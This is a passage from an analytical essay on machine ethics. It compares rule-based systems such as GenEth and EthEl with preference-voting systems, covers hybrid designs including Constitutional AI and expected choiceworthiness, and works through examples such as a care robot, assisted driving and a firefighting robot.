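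If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale. From all six cases, it learned to prefer an action that meets any of these conditions:

- It is better for staying in lane by at least 1.
- It is better at preventing a collision by at least 1.
- It is better at preventing harm to people by at least 1.
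- It is better for the speed limit by at least 1, and worse at preventing harm by no more than 1.
- It is worse by no more than 1 on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

The principle fits all six cases but can fail on a seventh. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards him. Taking control is better for lane-keeping by 2, so it is preferable under the first clause. Leaving her in control is better at preventing harm by 4, so it is preferable under the third. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which amounts to a tie. Anderson and Anderson warn that so few cases cannot cover every situation an assisted-driving system might encounter. If an ethicist added this one, GenEth would have to tighten the first clause, perhaps by excluding actions that do much worse at preventing harm.

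Hooker and Kim object to putting a number on autonomy. In their example, a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. They argue that a duty-based system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to protect her, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but GenEth does not add them. Its principle can include a minimum on autonomy, which blocks an action however large its benefits are. Whether the principle includes such a minimum depends on the cases the ethicists provide.

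### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then ran what they call an Ethical Turing Test, comparing the system's answers to 28 multiple-choice questions with those of five ethicists.

The five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The most disputed domain was refusal of treatment, which Anderson and Anderson consider too sensitive for a machine.

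The total is weaker evidence about new cases than it appears, because about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned. A principle that fits all its training cases must reproduce their verdicts, so those questions test only whether other ethicists share the verdicts. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more clearly. That would bring the ethicists' view of each case closer to the system's description of it, but it would not improve the principle.

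### A patient refuses her medicine

According to CogSci Summaries, a website of paper summaries, Anderson and Anderson's system EthEl decides when a care robot should remind a patient to take medicine and when a refusal warrants contacting someone. For example, a patient might refuse a prescribed medicine that would make her a little more comfortable, and the robot would have to either accept her refusal or notify its human overseer.

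As Hooker and Kim present the case, the relevant duties are to avoid harm, provide benefit and respect autonomy. The option to notify scores (0, 1, −2) on these duties, in that order, and the option not to notify scores (0, −1, 2). Ethicists prefer the second option.

A useful principle needs more than one verdict. Suppose the ethicists also consider a patient who refuses a heart medicine that she needs. In this case, notifying scores (1, 1, −2), not notifying scores (−1, −1, 2), and the ethicists prefer to notify. GenEth's method could then produce the principle that an action is preferable if it is better at avoiding harm by at least 1, or if it is worse on harm by no more than 1 and worse on autonomy by no more than 3. Under this principle, the robot does not notify about the comfort pill, because of the second clause, but does notify about the heart medicine, because of the first.

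A voting system could use the same three properties as features. Suppose 60 of 100 voters have the weights (1.0, 0.2, 0.3) and the other 40 have (1.0, 0.5, 0.1). For the comfort pill, the difference between notifying and not notifying is (0, 2, −4). Notifying scores 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 for the first group and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the second, so the vote is 60 to 40 against notifying, and the robot does not notify. For the heart medicine, the scores are 1.2 and 2.6, so everyone votes to notify.

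| | Duty-based principle | Vote on learned preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Duties, a scale for each, and ethicists' verdicts on a few cases | Features, many people's comparisons, a form of preference model and a voting rule |
| Needed when she refuses | Scores for both actions on each duty | Feature values for both actions |
| Returned for the comfort pill | Don't notify, with the clause that applied and the case behind it | Don't notify, by 60 to 40 |

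Both systems make the same two decisions, but they respond differently to a patient who refuses the comfort pill because she is confused about what it is. If nobody recorded whether patients understand their refusal, her case has the same numbers as the first one. When the ethicists say the robot should notify, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to identify what is missing. A preference model treats the opposite answers as noise and assigns a probability between them.

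Under Hooker and Kim's tests, by contrast, the robot should notify the overseer about the original patient. They assume that notifying has the higher expected utility. She may not want the overseer to know, but notifying does not stop her from doing anything she plans to do, so it does not violate her autonomy as they define it. If she would lose some privileges for refusing, the robot could notify only if she had given informed consent to this, for example when she entered the institution. Two rule-based systems can give opposite answers about the same patient because their designers define autonomy differently.

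### How rules compare with votes

A preference model can score any situation that its features describe, whereas a plain set of rules may contain nothing that applies or may forbid every option. GenEth's principles generalise beyond their training cases, and MedEthEx generalised from four cases, but the example of the child shows how this can fail. A learned model would rank the two actions in that example, though perhaps wrongly. Models learned from votes therefore cover unforeseen cases better, but this conclusion rests on argument rather than testing. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for checking whether ethical machines work as they should.

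Explicit rules are more consistent than people's raw judgements, but not clearly more consistent than a summary model. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study sometimes changed their answers to the same hard question, while a program that follows rules always gives the same answer to the same inputs. A program that uses averaged weights does too, and its rankings cannot form a cycle, whereas GenEth's driving principle can rank each of two actions above the other.

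Rules make it easier to explain a decision. GenEth can show the clause that determined its choice and the particular cases behind that clause. Someone who thinks those cases differ from the current one can then say why. A linear preference model can list its weights, but an average weight is not a reason that anyone gave. Conitzer and colleagues stress that a learned classifier should be interpretable, because ethics often requires people to explain why an action is right. However, builders of rule-based systems have not made full use of this advantage, as Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only about 35% of the systems in their survey explained their output.

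The best-supported advantage of explicit rules is that researchers can verify systems built from them. A model checker is a program that checks all of a system's possible behaviours against a specification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and colleagues used one on an agent that simulates the results of its actions and selects the most ethical. Arkoudas and colleagues implemented a deontic logic in a theorem prover. However, over half of the papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey reported only an informal evaluation or none. A proof also shows only that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong. Researchers can prove theorems about voting systems too, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for their summary model, but that theorem does not show whether a decision breaks a particular moral rule.

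A wrong decision is usually easier to correct in a system built from rules than in one built from votes or learned judgements. One new case can force GenEth to change a clause, whereas an average over 1.3 million people hardly moves when one answer is added. Retraining Delphi on many thousands of corrected judgements removed only about half of its failures on the human-rights test. These examples are only suggestive, because they do not compare the two approaches on the same error. But rules become harder to maintain as they grow. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that strict rules need an amendment for every exception, which can make them extremely long.

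Votes deal better with disagreement because they produce a decision. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect agreement in many areas where people will use autonomous systems, and the 2018 journal version of *GenEth* still makes this argument. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway. If the ethicists cannot agree about the comfort pill, the robot will still either notify someone or not. GenEth cannot settle such a dispute, but it can help people understand it by showing whether they differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much weight it deserves.

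Rules also seem better for accountability, though this rests on argument rather than studies of how people assign responsibility. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the moral agent, so every rule must be one that a person can ethically put into a machine. A patient with a complaint then knows whose decision to challenge. Designers of a voting system should also answer for how they set up the vote, but they might say that the public made the choice, and no single voter may be able to answer for the result.

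### Choosing the predicates

Rule-based systems still have the problems of feature selection and value specification. Someone has to decide what a robot records, and might include comfort but not confusion, or hazard zones but not additional victims. Someone also has to define terms such as "harm" and "autonomy". A surgeon's cut is harmful in one sense, and notifying an overseer violates autonomy on one definition but not on another.

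Designers must make the same kind of choice about numbers. In the driving cases, taking control to avoid hitting a person scores 2 for preventing harm, while taking control when braking might cause a rear-end collision scores 4. Anderson and Anderson do not explain why the first number is lower. The difference did not affect their six verdicts, but it could matter if a car could prevent only one of these accidents.

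Even a machine with perfect definitions has to recognise when they apply. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For most of the others, a person had to help translate the situation into input for the machine, and could settle part of the moral question in doing so.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that both approaches have to combine competing considerations at some point. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.) They consider a moderation system that must decide whether to censor the photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Suppose the system gives censoring the photograph 3 moral points and allowing it 4. If any positive score counts as permissible, the system may do either, though it should prefer to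 allow the photograph. A designer chose the threshold and how to turn history, privacy and the protection of children into points. Baum and Slavkovik argue that replacing these choices with a vote moves them elsewhere, often into a learned model where they are harder to see.

The best defence of explicit rules is that people can inspect the choices behind them. Hooker and Kim could dispute the −2 for autonomy because Anderson and Anderson had published their reasoning. Readers can also question the harm scores in the driving cases and find the assumption in Olson's proof that one lie destroys all trust. This advantage is large over a neural network trained on free text, but smaller over a linear preference model with published weights.

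Inspection works only if designers publish what they built, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found that few papers included implementation details or code. Inspection also does not settle who is right. Anderson and Anderson state their definition of autonomy openly, as do Hooker and Kim, but the two pairs still disagree about the patient. She can read the rule that applies to her and argue that it is wrong, but her argument can change the rule only if someone with the authority to change it listens.

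## Combining rules with learned judgements

Explicit rules don't always settle what a machine should do, and a vote on learned preferences can select an action that no machine should take. Some designs therefore combine the two. Rules can remove options before a vote, developers can train a model on judgements guided by written principles, or a machine can count the verdicts of different moral theories as votes.

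Kevin Baum and Slavkovik separate two tasks that these designs tend to mix. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as how long a patient has waited and how long she would live. A doctor who allocates a kidney on her own judgement does only this. Social aggregation combines different people's views, which is all a clerk does when counting ballots. The crash system does both, because it uses each voter's weights to combine the features of an outcome and then averages across the voters.

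They also divide a machine's decision into three stages. The machine first evaluates each option by finding the relevant facts and what they count for, then assesses which options are permissible, and finally chooses one of those. It can apply a rule at the second stage and use a vote at the third.

### Rules first, votes second

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed extending their crash system with this division, beginning with simple settings where people can easily state the principles. They considered it the most important next step and a mainly conceptual problem, but did not build it.

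The machine needs a list of options, a set of rules and a preference model. It removes the options that break a rule, applies the vote to the rest and carries out the winning option. The order of these steps can change the result, even when the rules remove only an option that would have lost. In the life raft example, the Borda count gave group C 21 points, B 20 and A 16. Suppose a rule forbids the drone to fly over a burning fuel depot, and the only route to A crosses one. If the machine applies the vote before removing A, C still has the most points and gets the raft. If it removes A first, B beats C by 10 to 9.

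Filtering first seems better, since a forbidden option should not affect the choice between permitted ones. But it also lets whoever drafts the rules influence decisions that the rules were meant to leave to the voters. The crash system's summary model avoids this because removing losing options never changes its Borda or Copeland winner. Removing a losing option can change the winner in a system that counts individual rankings, as the food charity's does.

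Some rules don't work as filters on options. Germany's ban on distinguishing between people by age prohibits a car from saving a child because she is a child, but allows it to save either a child or an adult. Both options therefore pass the filter, and the result of the vote may then depend on age, which the rule prohibits. Designers have to apply this kind of rule to the preference model, for instance by entering the same age for everyone.

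The filter can also differ between users. Baum and Slavkovik describe someone who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and wants a smartphone to block such images. A vote among all users about what the phone may show would override her on a matter that is arguably hers to decide. They suggest that in shared systems, a doctor or an elected representative might hold a similar veto because of their role.

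### Letting the data settle only the facts

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, discuss an earlier proposal to use written rules as constraints on what a machine learns by watching people. They object that if the machine still learns moral norms within those constraints, it is again treating what people do or prefer as a guide to what is right. The objection also applies to the extension of the crash system. Principles would decide the cases where people can state them, but popular preference would still decide the hard cases, where a justification matters most.

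In their own hybrid, learning has a smaller role and, they write, "does none of the normative work". Principles of generalisation, autonomy and utility, expressed in Hooker and Kim's formal logic, each yield test propositions about an action plan. Machine learning estimates whether these propositions are true, and the plan is ethical only if they are.

For example, an ambulance driver might turn on his siren because he must not be late. The test proposition is that the siren would still clear his way if every driver with that reason used one. A model trained on traffic data might help to estimate whether this is true. A survey in which 90% of drivers approved of the practice would not count, because their approval would not make the proposition true. Kim and colleagues allow observed preferences as evidence, but only as facts to which a principle applies. Unlike the GenEth system, they would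 not use ethicists' verdicts as the standard either, because research has found that professional ethicists' judgements of cases are as open to bias as anyone else's.

This design separates opinion from justification more cleanly than the filter does, but the model would have to predict a world unlike the one it learned from, because nobody has observed a city in which every late driver has a siren. The utility principle also requires an estimate of how much an action benefits or harms everyone it affects. To make that estimate, a designer has to compare different people's gains and losses on a common scale, which is the same difficulty that voting systems face when they try to use the strength of preferences.

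### When the rules exclude everything

Baum and Slavkovik show how easily a filter can rule out every option. In one version of their example about the photograph "Napalm Girl", a moderation system considers three facts about a post in a news article on chemical weapons. A plus means that a fact favours an option, and a minus means that the fact counts against it.

| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
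|---|---|---|---|
| Censor the post | + | 0 | − |
| Allow the post | − | + | + |

If an option needs at least two pluses to be permissible, the system may allow the post but may not take the other option. If a single minus is enough to exclude an option, neither is permissible. Only the threshold differs between the two cases; the facts, and whether each counts for or against an option, are the same.

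Baum and Slavkovik list three fallbacks: choose the least objectionable option, ask a person, or put off the decision. A moderation system can use any of them. A car with failed brakes can use only the first, so somebody must decide beforehand what makes one violation less objectionable than another. Designers could rank the rules and drop the lowest-ranked ones until some option is allowed, much as Greene and colleagues suggested with their softer, ranked constraints. But the ranking is another moral judgement, and usually a harder one than the rules. Most people would accept both "do not hit someone who is crossing lawfully" and "do not drive onto the pavement", but many would hesitate over which to break.

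The machine could also go back to choosing among all the options by vote. That guarantees a decision, but it suspends every rule when all the options are bad. Popularity alone would then decide between an option that breaks a trivial rule and one that violates a basic right.

A prohibition can exclude every option, but a rule that keeps whichever options do best on some measure always leaves at least one. The kidney exchange uses the second kind of rule. It keeps only the solutions that help the most patients, and the learned scores break the ties. The drawback is that such a rule permits the best available option even when all the options are bad.

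### Principles written into a model's training

Chatbot developers have combined principles and judgements by using written principles to produce the comparisons from which a model learns. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It starts with a list of principles in ordinary language, such as "respect privacy". In the first phase, a language model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgements replace human comparisons in reinforcement learning. The trained chatbot has no separate filter to check its answers against the list.

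According to Anthropic's public explanation, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes it from January 2025, the model drew one principle rather than considering the whole list each time it revised or compared answers, though each principle came up many times during training. This resembles the lottery in which a machine follows one randomly chosen voter, with principles as the voters. Suppose the list has ten principles, each equally likely to be drawn, and six of them favour answer A over answer B. About 60% of the comparisons will then favour A. If the developers add two principles that restate one of the other four, the split becomes six to six. Repeating an idea in the list therefore gives it more weight, whether or not the developers intended this.

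The usual process then fits a reward model to the training comparisons, which amounts to something like a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution also results from aggregation, because somebody had to combine different people's preferences about which principles to include.

A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, developed a way to learn the principles from users instead of having developers choose them. This is a form of social aggregation, and it does not by itself determine what the model should do when two popular principles conflict. Suppose 90% of participants approve of "protect free speech", 90% approve of "avoid racism and sexism", and a user asks for help writing a legal but racist pamphlet. The approval votes don't show which principle should yield. The organisers could also ask about priorities, but participants may want free speech to prevail in some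 cases and not in others.

### The discretion that principles leave

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues measured how much a list of principles leaves open. They took 21 principles that Collective Constitutional AI had used as starting statements and applied them to two public datasets of human comparisons. One was the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, and the other was PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which answer each principle favoured, if either. There are three possible results:

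- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", which does better at referring people to experts.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, leaving an annotator to decide which one prevails. When no principle favours either answer, the principles give no guidance. Even when the principles agreed on an answer, the human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the general judgements in PKU-SafeRLHF.

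*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a follow-up, treats such cases as a misreading or disregard of the principles and concludes that written principles can differ greatly from those enforced in practice.

The inference in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) may well be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The annotators could not have disregarded the 21 principles, because they were never given them and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The "consensus" also consists of GPT-4o's judgements of what each principle implies, and when the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. Some of the human disagreement with the consensus may therefore reflect GPT-4o's errors or human concerns that the list omits.

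The conflicts show how annotators ranked the principles in practice. In Anthropic's data, they most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They usually decided against being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as expected in data about harmlessness. No principle won every conflict. Buyl and colleagues compared this ranking with those of several models by counting how many pairs of principles each model put in the opposite order from the annotators. A random ranking would reverse about half of the pairs.

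| Compared with human annotators in Anthropic's data | Pairs of principles in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after training on the rewards | 69.0%, 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B, before and after training on the rewards | 39.1%, 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% |

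The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the two small language models trained on those rewards did not move closer to those priorities. Buyl and colleagues conclude that training a chatbot on a reward model may not pass on people's priorities. They asked each language model which of two answers it preferred and did not examine the answers it wrote. Llama-3 8B also went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at this kind of question. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

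### Letting moral theories vote

A machine can also combine whole theories. The usual method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, comes from philosophical work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory *t* gives every action *a* a number, *t(a)*, for how choiceworthy the action is. Each theory also has a credence, *c(t)*, which is a weight between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. The machine picks the action with the highest value of

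c(t₁) × t₁(a) + c(t₂) × t₂(a) + …

The credences can represent one person's confidence in each theory, or the share of a population that supports it.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient in the next room. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin, which may save many diabetics, while a duty to help people in immediate danger favours saving the patient.

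| Theory | Credence | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Duty | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Although utilitarianism has more support, the robot saves the patient because the choice matters more under the duty-based theory. If the patient's score under that theory were 1 instead of 3, the total would be 0.4 and the robot would save the insulin. The decision therefore depends on how the two theories' scores compare, and neither theory includes a way to convert between them.

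A theory that assigns extreme scores can decide the outcome even if its credence is very low. If a third theory with a credence of 0.01 scores saving the insulin at 1,000, and the other two credences are reduced in proportion, the insulin now wins by about 10.6 to 1.2. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A designer could prevent it by using only each theory's ranking of the options, but then a theory with a credence above one half would win every majority comparison, which would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

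### When every theory agrees and still loses

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation. A small robot with seconds to act cannot reliably forecast the end of a blockade, so utilitarian calculation deserves less weight there. Rules deserve less weight in situations their writers never foresaw, as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles. Since a theory may be reliable about one action and unreliable about another, Szabo and Modgil give each action its own set of credences. One of their two methods multiplies a theory's original credence by a reliability score between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

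They proved that this can violate the weak Pareto principle, which is Arrow's Pareto condition with theories in place of voters. Their example replaces the duty-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories now favour the insulin. The original credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Every score has a reliability of 0.1 except two-level utilitarianism's score for the patient, which rests on a simple rule about saving lives and has a reliability of 1.

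| Theory | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, which contradicts both theories. The theorem applies whenever the adjustments are flexible enough to produce any set of credences and the method of combination lets one theory's high score for an action outweigh another theory's lower score for a rival action.

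Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are merged. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. I think the comparison suggests that it is a fault.

 

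The figures for each department were a better guide to how Berkeley treated women than the merged figure, which was misleading. By analogy, the robot should trust the two theories' shared verdict over the total.

A better defence is that both theories favour the insulin because of the same unreliable forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the method doesn't take this into account. Both scores for the insulin are equally unreliable, so the rescaling restores the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the insulin keeps the 2.2 it would have had with a perfect forecast. The patient ranks above the insulin only because the theory under which the patient scored zero has lost most of its influence.

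Baum and Slavkovik describe a way of handling uncertainty that avoids this problem. The machine assigns a probability to each pairing of a possible situation with a moral theory, and uses the same probabilities to evaluate every action. If one action scores higher than another under every theory in every situation, it must also have the higher total. Suppose a utilitarian values saving the insulin at 10 if the blockade lasts and at nothing if it ends, and values saving the patient at 1 either way. If the blockade has less than a 10% chance of lasting, a utilitarian would save the patient. Because utilitarianism's verdict already takes the uncertain forecast into account, the machine doesn't have to overrule a verdict on which all the theories agree.

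### Where the difficult choices end up

The designs combine considerations and people's views at different points:

| Design | Combines moral considerations | Combines people's views |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, then a vote | When the rules exclude options, and inside each voter's model | In the vote on the remaining options |
| Principles that yield factual tests | In the principles and the tests | Only as facts, such as who would gain or lose |
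| Principles used in training | Whenever a judge compares two answers | In writing the list, and in fitting rewards to many judges' comparisons |
| Expected choiceworthiness | In each theory's scores and in the total | In the credences, if they are shares of a population |

The table supports Baum and Slavkovik's view that a vote only moves the moral choices elsewhere, since every row has an entry in the middle column. They conclude that designers should state their assumptions, let others challenge them and remain ready to revise them, not that designers should stop consulting people.

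Combining rules with voting removes some difficulties. A rule-based filter can guarantee that a machine never takes a certain kind of action, however many people vote for it, which no method of averaging can do. When the rules permit several options, the machine can use a vote to choose among them. Neither benefit depends on solving moral philosophy, and the filter's guarantee holds even if the preference model is poor.

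The remaining difficulties arise in cases the rules don't settle, and redrafting the rules mostly replaces one difficulty with another. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but probably creates more conflicts between them. Making principles more specific reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Either way, someone has to judge the remaining cases, such as by deciding whether a ban on considering age also covers life expectancy.

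Szabo and Modgil suggest that people could settle some of these cases by exchanging reasons with the machine. In their example, an assistant program reminds a user, Sally, that she usually prefers hotels that are good value, which favours Lanzarote over Malaga. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so the smaller carbon footprint of the Malaga trip matters more this time. The program records her reason along with her choice. This could work for one person planning a holiday, but it doesn't resolve cases where the people in the conversation disagree or where there is no time to talk.
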